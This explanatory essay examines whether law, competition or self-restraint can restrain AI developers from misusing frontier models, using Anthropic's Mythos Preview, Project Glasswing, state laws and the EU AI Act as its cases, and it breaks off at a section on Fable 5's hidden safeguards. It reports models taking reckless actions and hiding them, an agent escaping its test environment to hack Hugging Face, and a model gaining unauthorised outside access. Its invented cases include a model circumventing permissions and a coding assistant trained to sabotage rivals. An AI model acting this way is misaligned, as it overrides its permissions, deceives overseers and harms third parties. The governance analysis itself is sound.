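# Can competition or self-restraint stop an AI company from misusing its most powerful models?

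## What does it mean for an AI company to misuse its own models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A handful of private companies train these models. The company that trains and controls a model, called its developer, mostly decides for itself whether to sell the model, to whom, on what terms, and what to use it for in-house. Developer misuse is a developer's harmful or deceptive use of its own model. It does not include misuse by outsiders, such as a criminal who rents a chatbot to write malware.

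In late 2026 the leading developers are American. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48. The firm listed new models from OpenAI and Google in November. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from China; one of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 42. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of its control over the model on publication, because nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic and OpenAI stay in control of their best models by keeping the parameters and selling access.

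Release means making a model available outside the company, to everyone or to chosen customers. Internal deployment means using a model for the company's own work, which can begin long before a release or go on without one. Anthropic's staff had wide use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the model's technical report, *System Card* (2026). The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

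### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its most capable model so far generally available, an odd decision for a company that makes its money selling access to models. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), his blog review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz could name only one precedent, OpenAI's much weaker GPT-2.

The reason was hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, that the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model improved even more at turning flaws into working attacks, called exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested it on flaws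 in part of the Firefox browser. It produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks. Carlini and colleagues attributed its abilities to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests that rivals making the same gains would develop the same abilities.

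Outside tests support a good part of the claim. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recorded a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which gathered about fifteen benchmarks, also found a major advance in building exploits.

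The company's own figures are harder to judge. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, complained that outsiders could not tell how many false alarms the model had raised besides the highlighted findings. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) partly answered this. People checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated serious, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. That is a good rate, but it covers only findings the model rated as serious, not everything it flagged. After five months of published results, *Anthropic Glasswing receipts*, an audit by the security firm VulnCheck, still found figures that did not reconcile, though it accepted that such tools are very good at finding bugs.

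Anthropic argued that holding the model back from general release would give defenders a head start. The skill that helps a defender patch a program also helps an attacker break into it, and more than 99% of the flaws the company had found were still unpatched at the time of the announcement. Anthropic limited the release voluntarily, stating in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own published safety rules, did not require the decision.

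Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The recipients were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

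Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the company had briefed US officials beforehand, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. When the company wanted to extend access to 120 companies, the White House objected, partly over a shortage of computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a spokesperson denied any shortage and called the talks with the government collaborative. The expansion went ahead about a month later.

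On 2 June Anthropic still said it had not developed safeguards robust enough for general access. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Three days later, export controls forced Fable 5 off the market for a time. Anthropic both set the "robust enough" standard and judged that Fable 5 met it. The less restricted line, now Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is still available only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists.

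### What people made of the decision

Opinions of the April decision depended a good deal on what people compared it with, and supporters compared it with what else a company in that position could have done. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #2* (2026) that Anthropic "had the ability to hack into basically anything" and gave that power up. The same post quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed, with low confidence, that publishing the model's parameters in February would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary" because open-weight models were perhaps six months from matching the best closed ones at finding bugs. An editorial in Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called the process public-spirited.

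Critics compared Anthropic's decision to restrict access with a world in which somebody accountable decides. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no regulator could have demanded the restriction, no government could have stopped the company from choosing otherwise, and the next company with the same abilities might release them widely. Schneier on Security objected that a private firm was deciding whose infrastructure gets defended first. Early access had gone mainly to the biggest vendors of widely used software, and the essay called for extending it to specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. Anthropic has limited staff and expertise, so it will miss some flaws, and if one is in the software of a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say in the decision. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap*, an essay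 on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a company would respond if a powerful authoritarian state also demanded access.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, doubted the motive and accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic, and was keeping its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public at about the same time. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the British test results. It could still be partly true, since a company can use a real danger to promote its model.

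The first two groups disagree less than they seem to. Schneier on Security called Anthropic's conduct responsible by all appearances, and Just Security called its choices reasonable, but both objected that the outcome depended on those choices. Supporters reply with an argument Mowshowitz takes from the policy writer Dean Ball, that a US government with tight control over AI companies might have preferred to keep the exploits for its own use rather than let Anthropic share them so the flaws could be fixed.

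### Four kinds of developer misuse

Withholding Mythos Preview was not misuse, but it shows what a developer with worse intentions would have access to. Misuse could take four forms, each illustrated here with an invented example.

A developer can use its model against outsiders by breaking into their systems, manipulating their beliefs, or trading against them. By 22 May Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and it was still working to report another 827 confirmed ones. There is no sign that it exploited any of them, but a less scrupulous company could have used the unreported flaws to break into other people's software. In a hypothetical case, a developer's unreleased model finds a security flaw in the file server of a publicly traded drug maker. The developer keeps the flaw secret for a month, uses it to read the results of a clinical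 trial before publication, and buys the drug maker's shares.

Hidden behaviour is harder to catch because the victim has chosen to use the model. For example, a developer could train its coding assistant to write slightly slower and buggier code whenever the project looks like a competing AI product. The customer might not suspect sabotage, since models also give mediocre answers without it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes a milder real case, in which Fable 5 quietly passed some requests to a weaker model for its first two days.

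A developer can also use its control of access against customers or rivals. Suppose a software firm builds a product for lawyers on top of a developer's model. The developer then launches its own legal product, and the firm's access to the next model is delayed by five months, officially for a safety review. An honest safety review would look the same from outside. Project Glasswing drew suspicion for this reason. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked who benefits when the best models go to companies that already dominate the industry, and whether talk of danger was cover for a lack of computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* noted that people who work on AI accountability were not included. Anthropic has a fair defense of its choice of partners: it estimated that, for most of those it added in June, a major attack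 could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic made that estimate itself, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* summed up the arrangement as one in which Anthropic decides.

Finally, a developer can misuse a model without bad intent, by releasing or running it recklessly. Greenblatt's guess gives some idea of how much harm a reckless release might do. The danger of running a model in-house is less familiar. Anthropic reported in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that its staff had come to use the model broadly, often with more freedom and less frequent human involvement than they gave earlier models. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases earlier versions of it seemed to hide that they had done so. Anthropic had anticipated some of this risk and, for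 the first time, held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, though a day may not be long enough.

Suppose an AI company, behind on a deadline, gives an unreleased model administrator rights over its data centres for a weekend, with nobody approving the model's actions. The model lacks a permission it needs, works around the restriction, and brings down a network that two hospitals share. Economists call this a negative externality, or third-party harm, because the people hurt neither sold the model nor bought it.

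Delaying a model's release out of caution can prolong the risk inside the company. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release Mythos, even in a version that refused too many security requests. He argued that keeping models for internal use is risky and that a developer learns much more about a model once it is in general use. Mowshowitz, who quotes Barak, rejected the advice because defenders needed time to secure at least the major systems. Both points seem right, but they favor opposite decisions, since the company may miss problems in a model it withholds and attackers would exploit one it releases.

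### Misuse by customers

Misuse by customers is a separate problem. Many of the safeguards around a commercial model exist to deal with it, including filters that block dangerous answers, usage policies, and checks on who is buying. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview.

Such safeguards do little to restrain the developer. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and is used in some of the company's testing. A developer can have an unfiltered model whenever it wants one, so even a company that polices its customers very well may have no one policing its own use.

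In some cases, both the developer and the user are at fault. If a developer releases a model carelessly and a gang uses it to rob a bank, the gang has misused the model and the developer has been reckless. Theft and leaks are different. Just Security cited reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement. Neither a customer nor the company chose this use, but it bears on how carefully the company was guarding the model.

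Three things might restrain a developer: law, market discipline and self-restraint. A state can use law to forbid an act in advance or punish it afterwards. Market discipline is the pressure on a company from customers, staff or investors who can leave for a rival. Self-restraint consists of limits that a company sets for itself and can change without anyone else's agreement. In April 2026, self-restraint kept Mythos Preview from general release.

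## Can a leading AI company legally do whatever it wants?

No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back. It is a short step from that fact to a much broader claim, that a leading AI company can do whatever it wants. Written out as an argument, the claim goes roughly like this:

1. No public authority can forbid a developer to release a model.
2. No public authority can see what a developer does with its models in-house.
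3. If the authorities can neither forbid a release nor see internal use, the law does not restrain the developer.
4. So the only restraints left are the developer's goodwill and pressure from its rivals.
5. A developer that is far enough ahead has no rivals that matter.
6. So a dominant developer can do whatever its goodwill allows.

Premise 5 depends on technology and markets rather than on law. *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to defending the conclusion on those grounds. It argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until the police and the military had to rely on the leading company. But a company powerful enough to ignore the law would still be breaking it, so this claim about power doesn't settle what the law forbids.

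Premise 3 looks weak even before we consider specific laws. Most laws punish violations after the fact rather than requiring permission or constant monitoring. An accountant needs no licence to open a client's books, for example, but embezzlement is still a crime. But punishment deters a company only if it expects to be caught and to lose more than it gained. If a company cares only about money and sees a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000, so it would profit from any violation worth more than that. Deterrence therefore depends on who could detect a breach and how large the penalty is, as well as whether the law covers the act.

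### Laws that apply to every company

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to intentionally damage one by sending it code. The Act has no exemption for AI developers. In the invented case of the drug maker, the employees who used a model to break into the file server would be committing the crime, with the model as their tool. Trading on the trial results would probably add securities fraud. In 2015, US authorities charged a ring of hackers and traders with profiting from unpublished press releases taken from newswires. Both offences can carry prison terms, which a convicted executive would have to serve personally.

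The statute fits much less well when nobody meant to attack anyone. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported both incidents, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, points out that a human who did what OpenAI's agent did would have committed several crimes. But the American offence requires intent, and there is no sign that either company intended a break-in. Even the provision on reckless damage applies only where the access itself was intentional. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI's team noticed abnormal communications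 during tests in May and let the training continue. If true, this is evidence of carelessness, which the statute mostly does not punish.

Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that sold a coding assistant as its best work, while training it to sabotage certain customers, would be deceiving them in the ordinary sense. The FTC can also demand documents before it has proved any wrongdoing. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. This is a problem for premise 2, because documents about incidents are likely to cover internal use.

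The FTC's penalties are weaker than its powers to investigate. It generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed the FTC's main way of recovering customers' money. Just Security suggested that the FTC could enforce limits set in advance for frontier models, but someone would have to set those limits first.

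Antitrust law is the most obvious recourse when a developer uses its control of access against a rival. American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but it does not forbid being a monopoly. Since *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), courts have been very reluctant to make a company deal with its rivals. The legal-software firm that waits five months for the next model would probably lose an antitrust suit, especially while two developers are tied at the top of the rankings and neither looks like a monopolist. European law is somewhat more likely to require a company to deal with its rivals, but only if the company is dominant.

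A developer that pulled far ahead would be exposed to antitrust suits that pose little threat to today's developers. But such suits can take years. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and didn't win its ruling on liability until August 2024. A developer with a large lead in AI might do damage in much less time.

Contract law protects customers only as far as their contracts do, and the developer usually writes the terms. These commonly cap damages and reserve the developer's right to change or suspend the service. A bank or a large software company can negotiate better terms. A hospital that is not a customer has no contract with the developer, so if the developer's model causes its network to fail, the hospital would have to rely on civil liability law.

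### The state laws on frontier models

Three states have passed laws that require a developer to assess a model's dangers before releasing it. California's governor signed the first, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a final amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

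The three statutes share most of their wording. The full texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

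A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from its own internal use of models. Before or at release it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main differences are these:

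| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
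| Compulsory outside check | None | None, but the office can add reporting rules | Yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These laws define harm in a way that doesn't fit developer misuse. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime. A cyberattack or serious crime counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

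That last condition fits a runaway agent but not a company whose managers direct the attack. On a plain reading, a developer that carefully supervised its model as the model broke into a competitor's systems would fall outside this part of the definition, however large the damage. The drug-maker case also fails because nobody dies and the statutes do not count a fall in share value as property damage. All three laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so they offer little protection against misuse that a government has authorised.

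The threshold for a critical incident is similarly high. An incident counts only if a loss of control causes death or bodily injury, if there is catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face, as publicly described, may well not have been reportable in California, unless the agent's deception of OpenAI met the last of these tests.

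Still, premise 2 is no longer quite true. Three states will soon receive regular summaries about internal use, and California should already be receiving them. But the developer writes those summaries and decides what to assess. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems right. The law does help whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who doesn't work on those risks but learns of sabotage in a coding product would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

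Illinois has gone furthest towards an answer. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. Auditors must have access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. But they measure the developer against its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so it could write a weak framework and pass.

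The state laws make self-restraint partly enforceable. A large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

None of the three laws provides a power to stop a release because the model is dangerous. Just Security criticised California's law for this, because it requires companies to report on their mitigations but does not require them to halt. New York and Illinois come nearest on paper, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only registers the company, listing names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

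The fines are small for companies of this size. The smallest developer that California can penalise has annual revenue of just over $500 million, so the maximum fine per violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A state lawsuit would publicly embarrass a developer and bring demands for documents, which might worry it more than the fine.

### The European Union

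The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties and a broader idea of harm. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The definition has no minimum number of deaths and no exception for conduct that a human supervises.

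Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, which can be well before release. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Its safety chapter singles out four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the code. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

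These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Through its AI Office, the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can also punish a company solely for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

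Premise 1 is therefore false in Europe, though in a limited way. A developer does not need approval to put a model on the European market. The Commission can later remove it from that market, but this does not stop people from using copies of an open-weight model they already have, or affect the model's availability in other markets.

The AI Office has started to use its powers, mostly to ask questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reported more than 30 recipients. Euronews reported that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg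 report that both companies were expected to face EU investigations.

It is hard to tell how far enforcement will go. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical "compliance dialogues" with companies and use its formal powers only when those are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

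A legal problem is also central to premise 2. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu argues that most of the duties therefore apply only once a model is placed on the market, so a model still in testing may escape them. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents.

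The Act's text partly supports both sides. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The duty to notify during development also makes little sense if the law does not apply to a model before its release. An investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic could force the Commission, and perhaps a court, to settle the question.

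### How much of the claim survives

The table sets these laws against the four kinds of developer misuse: attacks on outsiders, hidden behaviour, abuse of access and recklessness.

| Law | Misuse it reaches | Before or after the harm | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | Deliberate attacks on outsiders | After | The victim, investigators, staff |
| Consumer protection (FTC) | Hidden behaviour; false claims about access or safety | Usually after | Customers, staff, the FTC by subpoena |
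| Antitrust | Abuse of access by a company with market power | Usually after | The rival that lost access |
| Contract | Hidden behaviour and abuse of access, if the terms cover them | After | The customer |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Recklessness that risks a catastrophe | Reports before, penalties after | Staff, attorneys general; in Illinois, auditors from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Recklessness; attacks or hidden behaviour that create systemic risk | Both, though the reach before release is disputed | The AI Office, through documents and model access |

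A leading AI company plainly cannot carry out deliberate attacks or defraud its customers legally. If it hacks, steals or trades on stolen information, it commits the same crimes as anyone else, and its executives could go to prison.

Even in the United States, a leading AI company can't always release whatever it wants. No federal statute lets an official block the release of a frontier model because it is dangerous, though bills in Congress would change that. But in June 2026, the government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described American decisions about models as passing through improvised channels. When Amazon had concerns, it took them to the Treasury secretary. As a result, neither developers nor the public can be sure whether anyone will stop a release.

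The claim is closest to true when the conduct is lawful or nobody outside the company can see it. A developer that favours its own product for legal work over a customer's faces little risk in American courts unless it holds a monopoly. If it makes a coding assistant slightly worse for some customers, it breaks the law, but the customers may never notice. A developer that lets an unreleased model operate freely in its data centres for a weekend may break no law if nothing goes wrong. Even if the model brought down a network shared by two hospitals, SB 53 might not require the developer to report the outage to California, as long as the network came back before any patient was hurt.

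## Can customers and rivals punish a company that abuses its models?

A developer that abuses its models can lose business even when the law does not reach it. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of this pressure. Someone unhappy with a firm can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because a firm takes complaints more seriously from customers who could go elsewhere. Loyalty delays exit, which can help if it keeps the most demanding customers around long enough to get the problem fixed.

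Hirschman also explained how exit can fail in a market with many firms. If every firm has the same fault, unhappy customers move from one to another and each firm gains about as many as it loses, so none has much reason to improve.

### How the pressure reaches a developer

Customers can put the most direct pressure on a company. A business that pays for a model by usage can often cut its spending the same day.

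Staff can leave too, and rivals are eager to hire them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. This showed how much power staff can have, but they used it to overrule the board that was supposed to oversee the company. Many of them also held shares, which gave them a reason to keep quiet about abuses that would hurt the company's value.

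Investors can object or sell their shares. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before it released Fable 5. A company preparing to go public has good reason to avoid a public fight with its customers. But investors want profits, so they have little financial reason to object to an abuse that earns more than it costs.

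Rivals have the skill to investigate each other and a motive to publish what they find. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports an alleged total of more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have found that. But Anthropic was investigating harm to itself, and a rival has much less reason to look into harm to strangers. A rival may also take what it knows to officials rather than the public, as Amazon did when it told them about a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

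Finally, a rival's model can help outsiders defend themselves. If another developer had sold a model of about the same skill, the drug maker in the earlier example could have used it to search its own file server and perhaps fix the flaw before the break-in. This defense works even if nobody detects the abuse, and even for people who have never bought anything from the developer that threatens them. But the rival's model must be available to the defender and nearly as good as the one being misused, and the defender still has to repair the flaws it finds, which was the slow part with Mythos Preview's discoveries.

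### The case for rivalry

In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) favors an outcome in which Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google roughly tie for first place in a highly competitive market. He draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Altman and xAI's Elon Musk. Each of the three men believes that the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI. Cowen thinks each also sincerely believes that the world would be best served if his own company won.

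Cowen states this preference without arguing for it at length. One argument for it is that three well-informed people each distrust the other two, and an outsider cannot tell which of them is right. It therefore seems safer if none of them gets far enough ahead for it to matter who is right.

In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, an essay for the Civitas Institute, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that a concentrated market serves the public badly and makes regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit, more likely. His main example is Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph. In 1883, a critic complained that ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. The American price per word was about three times as high.

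Frazier attributes the lower prices to a more competitive European system, but Britain had nationalised its telegraphs in 1870, so a state monopoly charged the low English rate. The comparison shows that a private monopoly can overcharge people, but not that competition lowered prices.

Frazier thinks competition can make AI models safer if customers understand the risks and can choose among models that differ in safety, price and ability. This argument does not depend on the telegraph. Large companies, for instance, might be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT because of Grok's risk profile, even where the two have similar abilities. Frazier believes customers are becoming better informed, partly through disclosure laws such as California's. He admits that the market is far from offering enough choice, since OpenAI had about 60% of the consumer market. To let more firms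 in, he would open up government datasets, fund shared basic research and build public computing centres.

He also admits that many companies at the frontier may make the worst outcomes more likely, such as losing control of a model or having one stolen. He accepts this because he considers stagnation under concentration practically guaranteed, but the histories of two industries are not enough evidence for that.

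The best argument for relying on competition is that nobody has to trust a chief executive's character or a regulator's competence. Customers can punish conduct that no law covers, and they can do it quickly. A programmer can switch coding assistants in an afternoon, while an antitrust suit can take years.

### Four conditions

The assistant that writes worse code for competing AI products, from the first section, is a useful test of how far this goes. Suppose that a start-up is using it. The start-up will take its money elsewhere only if all of the following are true:

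1. Somebody outside the developer sees the abuse.
2. The victim is a customer.
3. A comparable rival exists.
4. Switching is cheap.

The first condition is hard to meet, because the start-up must recognise the bad code as sabotage. The second matters because victims who aren't customers, such as a hospital that goes offline because of a model it never bought, can complain but have no business to withdraw.

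The third condition requires a rival that has a comparable model and does not commit the same abuse. Otherwise the start-up would only be joining Hirschman's circulating customers. The fourth requires that switching cost the customer less than the abuse does. A firm that has built its product around one developer's model may have to rewrite software, repeat its tests and retrain staff. If that costs $2 million and the abuse costs the firm $500,000, it will stay.

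Frazier's two requirements roughly match the first and third conditions. He says less about victims who are not customers, and market discipline protects those victims least.

### When misuse pays

A developer that cares only about profit will compare what it gains from an abuse with what it expects to lose. The reasoning is the same as for fines, with lost profit in place of the penalty. Misuse pays when

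*G* > *p* × *R* × *s* × *m*

Here *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of detection, *R* the developer's yearly revenue, *s* the share of revenue it would lose, and *m* the profit margin on that revenue.

In a hypothetical case, a developer with annual revenue of $68 billion could bring in $200 million by abusing its models, but would lose 5% of its revenue, or $3.4 billion, if customers found out. At a 40% margin, the lost profit would be $1.36 billion. The abuse would therefore be profitable on average if the chance of detection were below about 14.7%. The expected loss would be $136 million at a 10% chance of detection and $680 million at 50%.

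The answer is sensitive to who the victim is and how long customers stay away:

| Invented case, each with a gain of $200 million | Profit lost if detected | Expected loss at 10% detection | Expected loss at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of revenue lost for a year | $1.36 billion | $136 million | $680 million |
| 5% of revenue lost, but back after two months | $227 million | $23 million | $113 million |
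| Victim is a third party; 0.5% of revenue lost for a year | $136 million | $14 million | $68 million |
| Model never sold; no customers lost | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the second case, the developer apologises, fixes the problem and wins its customers back. The quick correction helps customers, but it also makes the punishment so light that the abuse would be profitable unless the chance of detection were at least about 88%.

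In the third case, the developer has hurt someone who isn't its customer. A few customers leave in disgust, but the developer loses less profit than it gains from the misuse, even if it is certain to be caught. Market discipline works badly against third-party harm because the customers who could punish the developer have not been hurt, and some may even have benefited.

Customers have even less power to punish the misuse of a model that the developer never sells. If the developer secretly uses such a model to trade shares, it has no subscribers who could cancel. Customers of the company's other products might leave if they found out, but outsiders have almost no chance of noticing a model they cannot use.

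A developer also cannot lose more profit in the market than its customers bring in. With these figures, a developer that stood to gain $2 billion from misusing a model would do so even if it expected to be caught. Those gains may well grow as models improve.

The calculation leaves out legal penalties, which would add to the loss. It also assumes that the company wants to make money, which Cowen doubts. If the people in charge mainly want to win the race to very powerful AI, they might accept a large loss for a lead. But the race is extremely expensive and customers help pay for it, so even people who don't care about profit have some reason to keep their customers.

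### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic gave critics an unusually clear case when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the introduction to the model's 319-page system card, the company disclosed that it would secretly weaken some of the model's answers.

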